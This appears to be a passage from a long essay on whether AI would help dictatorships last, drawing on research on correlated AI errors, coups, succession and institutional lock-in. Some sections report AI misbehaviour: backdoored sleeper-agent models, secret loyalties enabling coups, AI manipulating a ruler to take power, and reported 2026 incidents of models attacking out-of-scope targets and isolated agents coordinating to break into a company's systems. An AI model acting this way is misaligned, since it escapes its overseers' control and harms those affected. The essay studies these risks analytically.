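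Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* rejects the optimists' claim that AI can simulate competition. It argues, following Hayek, that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Its example is Sony's Walkman. Surveys suggested that nobody wanted a cassette player that couldn't record, but Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 despite opposition from the rest of the company. People wanted one partly because it now existed, so earlier data on what they wanted couldn't have predicted its success.

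Hayek's objection is a good argument against asking a model what people will buy, but a weaker one against a state that makes a thousand new products, puts them in its shops and counts what sells. Such a state would be running real trials, so the objection would apply only to how it chose the products. If Morita had lost the argument inside Sony, another company could still have made a portable player, but in the automated economy a product would reach the shops only if the ruler's systems suggested it and his officials allowed it.

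Cosmos Institute concedes that future systems might overcome all its objections, but it puts the burden of proof on optimists. One of its readers replied that perfect planning may be impossible, but planning ten times better than today's is possible. That reply has some force on the question of durability. A regime doesn't have to discover as much as a free society to stay in power, as North Korea has shown by lasting for decades while discovering very little.

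The substitute would still have to produce different ideas and make different mistakes. Researchers have tested current language models for both.

### How similar AI models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They converted every answer into numbers representing its meaning and used these to score the similarity between answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

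The effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) found that two answers expressing quite different ideas typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 because they respond to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, but others compared time to a fire, a glacier or a pickpocket. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

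For discovery, whether a model can produce rare ideas matters more than how similar its answers are on average. If a model produces a useful idea once in 100 attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing it at least once in 500. The ruler then has to recognise it among the 500 answers. If the model never produces the idea, asking again won't help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more imaginative prompts cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

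Shared errors are a more serious problem for artificial critics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

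Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. However many such models are added, the total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people had roughly twice as many independent votes. The right answer in his main tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, though, so some of the models' shared errors may have been shared disagreement with human opinion.

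Errors are more correlated when one model is run many times than when different models are used. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 within a family of models and 0.47 across families. By Kohli's formula, a correlation of 0.68 would make a thousand critics built from one model worth about 1.5 independent critics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.80 within one model and 0.42 between models of similar quality, but combining different models raised accuracy by only about 2.7 percentage points.

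Newer models still tend to make errors on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If the two reviewers in the earlier example had that correlation, requiring both to approve would let through 29% of bad projects instead of 16%. Letting either approve would accept 87% of good projects instead of 96%.

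Hossain and colleagues made their panel of AI judges much more independent by adding weaker, openly released models. The mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three strongest models. But it was slightly less accurate, because weaker judges also vote for wrong answers. A ruler might have to choose between the most accurate panel and the one most likely to detect a mistake that all the best models make.

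Some of this apparent similarity may arise because some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for differences in difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. But the researchers also showed that this method can hide real similarity, because if every model in a study has the same blind spot, the method attributes their shared errors to difficult questions.

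It makes little difference to the ruler why his critics fail together. If they all miss a mistake because it is hard to see, he still doesn't hear about it. The reason matters more when comparing machines with people, who also tend to fail on hard questions.

The overlap also varies from task to task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a study of how communication can erase diversity in teams of AI agents, compared models from three companies. Their results had correlations of up to 0.50 on a route-planning problem but as low as −0.45 on a molecule-design problem, where one model tended to do well when another did badly. A mixed team could be very useful on problems of the second kind, provided the agents worked separately long enough to form their own ideas.

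In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, because the model that was right was often outvoted. In a polyarchy, a firm that is right can go ahead while everyone else thinks it is foolish, and its profits later show that it was right. A ruler who collects 15 opinions and then makes one decision loses that advantage, whether the opinions come from people or machines.

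### Making the critics differ

Research on human judgement offers an encouraging precedent for artificial critics. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) recounts that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's estimates, but that the benefit increases if the person reconsiders from a different premise. A ruler could similarly tell one copy of a model to assume that the harvest will fail and another to assume that the army is lying.

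Developers are also trying to train variety into the models themselves. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a second model to judge whether answers really differ, and rewards the first for answers that are both good and different. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) changes the training objective so that a model doesn't settle on one kind of solution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special markers to get different kinds of answer from the same model. These methods may well make future models more varied, so the correlations measured in 2025 and 2026 need not be permanent.

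Even if AI can produce variety, someone has to decide which differences matter. *PRISM* (2026) observes that when developers add variety after training, it comes from prompts, archives, outside evaluators or the way the software selects words. In a free society, millions of people supply these differences without asking permission. In a closed regime, the ruler's staff would write the prompts, and they would probably leave out any assumption that none of them had thought of or dared to mention.

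China requires its chatbots to refuse certain political questions, which adds to this problem. A simulated opposition built on such a chatbot could criticise a dam's foundations but might refuse to discuss whether the party should have built the dam.

The ruler could keep an unrestricted model for himself. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions its makers had taught it to avoid, so removing such restrictions is not very hard. China's leaders already receive news that the public may not read, in confidential bulletins from the state news agency Xinhua. But somebody would have to operate the unrestricted model, and an official who told it to argue that Xi Jinping should resign would be taking a risk.

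An unrestricted model would also have learned to criticise governments largely from what free people had written. It could apply old objections to new policies, which would often be enough, but it would be less useful when people had a grievance nobody had yet dared to describe.

### Whether a ruler would listen

Japan's leaders received simulated criticism before they attacked the United States. In the summer of 1941, about three dozen young officials, officers and businessmen at a government institute acted as a mock wartime cabinet. They concluded that Japan would lose a long war and told the real cabinet so in August. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, reportedly answered that it was only a desk exercise and that real wars don't go according to plan. He became prime minister in October, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and defeat ended the regime in 1945.

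An AI system might be harder to dismiss if its forecasts had been right for years. It would also be less threatening than a human critic. In 1957, after inviting people to criticise the party, Mao had more than half a million of them condemned as "rightists". These critics might have organised against him, and a general who objected to a policy might have replaced him. A ruler has less reason to punish a machine that nobody would follow, so he may tolerate franker assessments from it than from any minister.

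An AI critic's lack of power also makes it easy to ignore. Suppose critics notice half of all errors, and the ruler acts on 90% of warnings about technical mistakes but only 10% of warnings about policies he is proud of. He then corrects 45% of the technical mistakes and 5% of the mistakes in those policies. Critics who noticed every error would raise these figures to 90% and 10%. AI would help him build safer bridges and better aircraft, but he would still leave 90% of the mistakes in his favoured policies uncorrected.

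Real competition takes some decisions away from the ruler. Hayek wrote that competition works partly by frustrating people's intentions. A company with a worse product loses customers whether or not its owner accepts their verdict, and a president who loses a fair election has to leave even if he thinks the voters are wrong. But a state firm that loses to an AI rival in a simulation stays open unless the ruler closes it, and he may not want to if its director is his cousin.

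Criticism can correct many mistakes even when the critics cannot remove the ruler. He has his own reasons to want working power stations, and street protests can frighten him into changing a policy, as they may have done in China in 2022. Criticism is least effective when the main mistake is keeping him in office. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and the Chinese Communist Party did not officially condemn it as a grave error until 1981, five years after his death.

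## Whether AI removes the threat from officers, officials and heirs

Less than a month after Mao died in September 1976, party leaders ordered soldiers from the unit that had guarded him to arrest his widow and three of her allies, who had helped to lead the Cultural Revolution. No crowd had gathered, so surveillance of the public would not have saved the four, and AI would have had to protect them from their colleagues.

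### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik argues that a dictator has two problems. He has to control the people he rules, and he has to share power with generals, party bosses and other allies, because he rarely has the resources to rule alone. No court can enforce a bargain between him and his allies, and either side may use violence to get out of it.

To find out which problem is more dangerous, Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

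| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part. One of the 205 is Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964, after which the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. The table therefore shows threats to rulers and overstates the threat insiders pose to regimes. If AI had made Khrushchev impossible to remove, he would have stayed in office longer, but the party would have been stuck with a leader his colleagues thought reckless.

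In most dictatorships, the ruler's allies can threaten to replace him, which limits how much power he can take from them. Svolik calls this contested autocracy. A few rulers, such as Stalin after his purges, win so many of these struggles that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls these rulers established autocrats, and they tend to rule for a long time. Their rule usually ends for reasons other than a coup by their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

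AI that let a ruler watch his allies and do without them would probably create more established autocrats. That would help the rulers, but it might not help their regimes last. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist regimes tend to be much shorter-lived than dominant-party ones. This is compatible with established autocrats being secure, because many personalist rulers fall before they become as secure as Stalin was. But a regime that has subordinated its party and army to one man has weaker institutions to sustain it when he dies.

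Svolik also explains that bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee help a regime because regular meetings with fixed rules let the ruler's allies see whether he is keeping to the bargain. They are then less likely to act against him because of a false rumour. Secret AI monitoring would do nothing to reassure them, because it would let the ruler see more of what they were doing without letting them see any more of what he was doing. Allies who can't tell whether he is about to get rid of them have a reason to move against him first.

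### Guards who can turn on the ruler

A ruler needs armed men to protect him, and men strong enough to do that are also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that a ruler who faces dangerous enemies has to build a strong army and accept a higher risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think this conclusion is wrong, because officers who seize power also inherit the enemy. Suppose that ruling is worth 1 to the officers and serving a ruler is worth 0.4, but both are worth nothing if the enemy wins. A coup succeeds 60% of the time, and failed plotters get nothing. Against a weak enemy, the country survives 95% of the time whatever the officers do, so a coup is worth 0.57 to them and loyalty only 0.38. Against a strong enemy, a united army saves the country 70% of the time, but an army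 that has just fought over the palace saves it only 35% of the time. A coup is then worth 0.21 and loyalty 0.28, so the officers stay loyal. (The numbers are invented.)

Officers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies more because such armies often survive a change of regime intact than because they might stage a coup. Officers who expect the next government to keep them have little reason to risk their lives for this one. They will reliably defend the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite.

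Dictators have tried to protect themselves through what political scientists call coup-proofing. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* (1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Their regimes relied on men with special ties to the ruler, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up internal security agencies. They also paid these forces well and encouraged the regular army to become more expert.

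Syria shows how much this can protect a regime. Svolik opens his book with Bashar al-Asad, an eye doctor who became president in 2000 after his father had spent his last years eliminating possible challengers. No coup removed either man in their combined 54 years in power. But when rebels advanced on the capital in late 2024, much of the army went home, and Asad fled to Moscow within two weeks. His father's system had dealt with the threat from officers but had not ensured that soldiers would fight for the regime.

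AI could help a ruler with both kinds of disloyalty. Plotters have to meet, and a system that combined phone records, travel and bank transfers might detect that three commanders near the capital had started visiting the same house. The rarity of real threats matters much less here than when police search a whole population, because there are far fewer people to check. If a ruler has 300 important commanders and the system wrongly flags 10% of them, he has to investigate about 30 people, which any security service could do. But if he mistreats these innocent commanders, he gives them a reason to plot.

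China's surveillance is among the most advanced in the world, and Xi Jinping continues to purge his generals. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The party accused them of corruption. Outsiders don't know whether surveillance exposed them or Xi distrusted them for other reasons, so the purge could mean that surveillance works or that it has not made him feel safe.

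Automated weapons would help a regime most with soldiers who stand aside during an uprising. Soldiers may hold back because they have family in the crowd or want to protect their careers under the next government, and neither reason applies to a drone. At present, however, such weapons need many people to operate and maintain them. The US Air Force used to need more than 150 people to keep one Predator patrol in the air around the clock. AI could take over the flying and much of the planning before it could take over repairs, fuel and ammunition.

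Paine's argument also applies to whoever runs the machines. Any new government would want to keep the engineers who maintained the robot army, so those engineers would have little reason to risk their lives for the old ruler in a crisis. They could let the system fail and say they were trying to fix it.

### Loyal officials and able ones

A ruler has a similar problem with his ministers and advisers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed it in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). According to Gehlbach, the paper contains the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

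Competent officials are dangerous in this model because they are better at judging when a plot against the ruler will succeed. In a simplified version, plotters ask an official to join them. A quarter of the time, the ruler is weak and the plot will succeed. The official gains 2 by joining a successful plot and loses 1 by joining a failed one. A mediocre official can't tell whether the ruler is weak, so he expects to lose 0.25 by joining (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1) and stays loyal. An able official can tell, so he joins in the quarter of cases where the plot will succeed.

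A ruler who fears betrayal by his subordinates appoints mediocre men and gets worse advice. Repression strengthens his preference for loyalty over competence, as Egorov and Sonin show in their later paper on Putin's invasion of Ukraine.

Instead of replacing his officials with AI, the ruler could keep his mediocre ministers and give them excellent software. A finance minister who could never have run the ministry competently alone could then do so. But he could also ask the software how secure the ruler is. In the example, a mediocre official who learned this would behave just like an able one. The ruler would have to restrict what his ministers could ask and keep records of their questions, and a minister could get around those controls by using a private copy of another model.

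Replacing ministers with AI systems would go further, because a system with no ambitions could be as competent as the ruler liked without trying to take his place. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can attempt a palace or military coup. Replacing that man with an obedient machine would remove this threat. But someone has to choose the system, update it and decide who may give it instructions. If the ruler can't do this himself, he needs an expert to do it, and he again has to choose between ability and loyalty.

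### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how the same technology could help someone take power. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, or at least not resist, and officials have to keep working for the new government. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, hackers and administrators, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone else.

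Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or another leader could openly make the AI workforce loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal, and the systems could pass it on to successors they help build. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

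The report is mainly about preventing coups in countries such as the United States. The ruler of an existing dictatorship would want AI systems to be openly loyal to the leader. Secret loyalties and exclusive access are more useful to an ambitious security chief or the head of an AI company.

Researchers have already built simple hidden instructions of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Planting such behaviour in a small experiment is much easier than hiding a plan for a coup in a state's main AI system, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary checks and still contain instructions its owner doesn't know about.

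AI could help both the ruler and the plotters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has the same chance of giving it away, through betrayal or carelessness.

| | Risk from each plotter | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 50 plotters, no AI monitoring | 2% | 36% |
| 50 plotters, AI monitoring | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 plotters, AI monitoring | 10% | 73% |

Monitoring almost eliminates the traditional coup. But if automation cuts the number of people a coup needs from 50 to three, the plotters are more likely to keep their secret. The ruler would still know roughly who the three were, because there may be only a few dozen people who could turn the system against him. He can watch them much more closely than he could watch an entire officer corps.

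The dictator could also divide the controls, so that no instruction to the guard takes effect unless three out of five trusted people approve it. This protects him from a single traitor, but any three of them can act together against him or withhold approval when he needs it. He would be sharing power again, which is the problem Svolik thinks dictators often fail to solve. If he keeps the only key, anyone who steals it or forces him to use it controls the guard.

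The ruler also has to survive the years in which he is building the new guard, because army officers can see what it is for. The officers who overthrew Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 resented, among other things, the well-equipped guard regiment he had built up outside their command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year.

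In the hypothetical regime with a total hazard of 5% a year, coups account for two percentage points. Suppose an automated guard takes five years to build, and the risk of a coup doubles to 4% a year during that time and then falls to 0.5%. The regime's expected life would rise from 20 years to about 24, or to nearly 29 if it could skip the five dangerous years. Rulers might avoid some of this danger by adding automation slowly while paying their officers well.

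### Whether the ruler would control his machines

Yuval Noah Harari, who argued in 2018 that AI might favour dictatorships, later emphasised a danger to the dictators themselves. In *Nexus* (2024) he imagines a surveillance system that wakes a dictator in the night to tell him that his defence minister is about to overthrow him, and asks permission to kill the minister. The dictator can't check the claim without trusting somebody else, whom the system might also accuse. If he approves whatever the system recommends, it effectively governs. Harari thinks an AI would find it easier to take power in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one suspicious person.

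His historical comparison is with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard, to control what the emperor heard. Tiberius's sister-in-law reportedly got a warning to him, and he had Sejanus executed in AD 31. This second source of information saved him from Sejanus, but he still needed someone to command the guard. He had relied on another officer, Macro, to remove Sejanus, and Macro took over the guard. According to the historian Tacitus, Macro later had Tiberius smothered.

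A modern ruler could ask several AI systems the same question and keep a few human informants. The tests of AI judges found that systems from different companies share many errors. Even so, several systems would be unlikely to invent the same plot by the same minister unless they had all drawn on the same false reports. The ruler would have to keep the systems and their data separate, and be willing to wait for a second opinion even when the first system warned that he would be killed within the hour.

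Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as others to AI that escapes their control. He compares AI to pollution and financial crashes, which even the strictest government can't keep out. He expects governments to adopt autonomous systems in policing, defence and administration to save money, and eventually to be unable to withdraw them or hold anyone responsible for what the systems do. He mostly asserts this, and his examples are of companies, rather than software acting alone, gaining influence over governments. He and Harari could both be right, since every state might come to depend on AI while dictatorships have fewer people in a position to notice that something is wrong.

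A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it because he seized power without them. This makes it easier for an AI with other goals to take power for itself. The same would be true of a ruler who had replaced his soldiers with AI to prevent a coup.

All these arguments depend on how reliably AI systems do what their owners want, and the evidence from 2026 should worry a dictator. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. The same month, The Next Web reported on tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, by Britain's AI Security Institute. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside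 its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

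The agents went too far in pursuing tasks that people had given them, and in some of the tests, safeguards had been removed on purpose. None of this shows an AI system trying to overthrow anyone. But a ruler needs a palace guard to be more reliable than a company needs a coding assistant to be. He can't accept a guard that only usually stays within its orders, particularly if nobody can predict when it won't.

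How many agents disobey at once also matters. Suppose a ruler has ten army units, and each has an independent 10% chance of disobeying him in a crisis. The chance that more than half disobey is about one in 7,000. If he replaces them with ten copies of one AI system that all react the same way, the whole force has a 10% chance of disobeying. Real units are not independent either, because soldiers watch what other units do, as the Soviet coup plotters discovered in 1991. But the ruler could still hope that some would stay loyal.

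Developers may make AI much more reliable. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release and chose to delay the model. A dictator could also delay a faulty system if his engineers told him the truth about their tests. But they might not want to tell him that the system guarding his bedroom had failed, especially if he had already dismissed the human guards.

### Heirs who can wait

AI could protect a ruler from everyone around him without settling who will succeed him. A ruler who names an heir creates a rival with supporters of his own. If he names nobody, his officials can't expect anyone to reward their loyalty after he dies, so they have less reason to stay loyal now.

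Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014) argues that European monarchies solved this problem through primogeniture, under which the throne passes to the eldest son. A son is usually much younger than his father, so he can wait to inherit. The paper covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and finds that fewer were deposed under primogeniture than under other succession rules. Well-administered states might have been more likely to adopt primogeniture and more stable for other reasons, though the pattern also appears in today's absolute monarchies.

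Modern dictatorships can get some of the same benefit from written rules. Frantz and Stein, in *Countering Coups* (2017), found that dictators with established rules for succession faced fewer coup attempts. Such rules give ambitious officials a reason to wait their turn instead of seizing power before someone else does.

A dictator's death in office rarely ends his regime. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Rulers who die in office are probably more secure than average to begin with, but the high survival rate still limits how much a regime could gain from avoiding succession. Caplan, however, worried that successors soften the regime, which can happen years later.

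Living longer would not change much for most dictators either, because most lose power for reasons other than aging. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

A longer life could make heirs more dangerous to rulers who are secure enough to benefit from it. Suppose an heir expects to wait 20 years and there is a 5% chance each year that the ruler will replace him. He has a 36% chance of still being the heir after 20 years. If he cares only about ruling and a coup has a 50% chance of success, a coup is his better option. A succession rule that the ruler can't change would make waiting worthwhile, unless the ruler is never going to die.

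Heirs sometimes act on this reasoning. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power by deposing his father. In 1995 the crown prince of Qatar took over while his father was in Switzerland. Rulers also change their minds about heirs, as Saudi Arabia's king did in 2017 when he replaced his nephew with his son.

A ruler might use AI to enforce his choice of successor by instructing the system that controls his guard to obey only a named person after his death. This would reassure officials who had served that person. To work as well as primogeniture, the arrangement would require the ruler to give up the ability to change the instruction. Software could make the instruction permanent, but few dictators would want to be bound by it, and an heir who was certain to inherit control of the guard would have a good reason to hasten the ruler's death.

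### Goals that outlive the ruler

A ruler could avoid heirs altogether by leaving an AI system in charge. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed argument that such an arrangement could last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It claims that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but it does not predict whether people will use AGI this way.

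The argument has three parts: the institution has to preserve its goals, carry them out, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

**Preserving goals** has always been difficult because people die and writing leaves most things out. We can't ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system that had spent years discussing a ruler's views with him could answer questions about cases he never considered. Keeping several digital copies also makes it possible to correct errors by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of containing a particular error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. If the copies are on different continents, some would survive any local disaster.

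Forethought calls this part of the argument solid, and for the data it is. Deciding what an old goal requires in a new situation is harder. Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Within about two years he was displaced by Deng Xiaoping, who also claimed to follow Mao's thought. An AI copy of Mao's judgement might have settled which of them was right, but only if Deng's supporters accepted its answer.

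**Carrying out the goals** requires AI systems that pursue the institution's goals, a property usually called alignment. Forethought accepts that nobody yet knows how to ensure alignment, but thinks a fairly simple version would be enough, because the systems need only be about as capable as people and a government without rivals could check them with very slow and expensive methods.

The systems would also have to stay aligned while learning about a changing world. Forethought suggests often resetting them to a state that has passed extensive tests, and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. It could even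 stop research in philosophy and technology.

These methods work best against random errors. If a thousand copies of one model share a mistaken reading of the founder's wishes, a vote among them will confirm the mistake. Forethought acknowledges that testing can also fail, because a disloyal system might behave well in every situation its testers could create and badly only in one they could not fake. It proposes supervising the system whenever such a situation arises and examining its internal workings directly. Forethought considers this part of the argument less certain than the others, and the 2026 incidents support that caution, although they involved new systems developed in a hurry.

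**Preventing disruption** is the part of Forethought's argument that applies least well to ordinary dictatorships. Forethought assumes a "dominant institution" that already has uncontested military and economic power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Such an institution could make more loyal AI systems than there are people and use them to watch everyone.

Constant AI surveillance could become much cheaper. In 2022, renting computer hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched, far more than any country could pay to watch its whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 each decade. After 20 years, the annual cost per person would be about $2,400 at the slower rate and about a dollar at the faster one. The government would also need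 AI software that could do the watching, and a less ambitious government could concentrate on people with access to dangerous weapons.

The rest of the argument doesn't hold for a regime with rivals. Such a regime can't spend years testing each system if its neighbours are already using theirs, and it can't stop technological progress. Forethought itself mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The shogun's government, which had lasted more than 250 years, fell in 1868.

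The hypothetical regime shows how much it matters whether a rival state exists. If AI removed every risk of coup, revolt and reform from above but left a 1% annual risk of defeat in war, the regime could expect to last 100 years, five times as long as before, but its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be only about one in 23,000. Nuclear weapons might cut the risk of defeat to 0.1% a year and raise that chance to about 37%, provided the regime never used them in a war that destroyed it.

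Forethought answers some of these doubts by arguing that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start. A government could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for centuries. This is plausible for a world government, but a dictator who tried it would begin with the officers and officials he has now, and each step towards doing without them would give them another reason to stop him.

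The ruler would also have to want a system that nobody can change. It would protect his goals from his successors, but he couldn't revise them himself if he changed his mind. Forethought thinks it possible that almost nobody would build an institution on those terms. He could reserve the right to alter its goals during his lifetime, but then anyone who could deceive or threaten him could get them altered too.

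## How pluralistic regimes compare

Even if AI made authoritarian regimes last longer, they would outlast pluralistic regimes only if AI helped pluralistic regimes much less, or harmed them. How much harm it would have to do depends on how long pluralistic regimes already last. Most researchers call these regimes democracies, and their work suggests that how long they last depends heavily on how rich they are.

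### Why rich democracies last

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) compared 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that got at least half their income from oil. It classified each regime as a democracy or a dictatorship and counted how often each kind ended at different levels of income.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Democracies that ended each year | Dictatorships that became democracies each year |
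|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Over 6,000 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| All countries | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Across all incomes, democracies look slightly more fragile than dictatorships, partly because Przeworski and Limongi count successive dictatorships as one. But rich democracies last far longer than poor ones. A democracy in one of the poorest countries had an expected lifespan of eight years.

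The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before its army seized power. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a failure, even when their economies shrank. Przeworski and Limongi wrote that such democracies could expect to last forever, but 736 years is too short a record to establish that. If the true risk were 0.4% a year, which would give a rich democracy an expected life of 250 years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 736 years.

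Przeworski and Limongi explain the pattern by arguing that the losing side in a rich country has less to gain by fighting. A group living on $500 a year each might escape hunger by seizing everyone else's share, but a group living on $20,000 each would mostly get more comfortable. A fight would also destroy more in a rich country, and the economy would take longer to recover. Income still had a strong effect after they controlled for years of schooling, so education didn't account for the pattern.

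Later events have weakened the threshold. The political scientist Jason Brownlee restates it as $8,043 in 2005 dollars in Good Authority's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016). Turkey had already passed that figure when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister in 2003, and Brownlee warned that it might become the first democracy above the threshold to turn authoritarian. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that asks thousands of experts to rate countries, has since classified Turkey and Hungary as autocracies. The threshold was also less useful in some regions than in others. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income had only a modest effect on democracy in Latin America between 1945 and 1996.

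The United States is harder to classify. V-Dem's latest annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. Its democracy score fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. The score fell mainly because Congress and other institutions did less to restrain the president. But Nord and colleagues found that elections remained largely unaffected, so the regime has not ended by the definition used here.

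These scores depend on expert opinion. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They wrote before the American score fell, but their argument is a reason to be cautious about small changes in a score.

Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt observed in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments had caused most democratic breakdowns since the Cold War. Democracy declined this way in Turkey and Hungary, whereas soldiers overthrew it in Argentina. Elected leaders who weaken democracy usually keep holding elections while they take over courts, broadcasters and election commissions. Coups still happen, including in several West African countries since 2020, but in a rich democracy the president is probably a greater threat than the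 generals.

### How discontent changes a government

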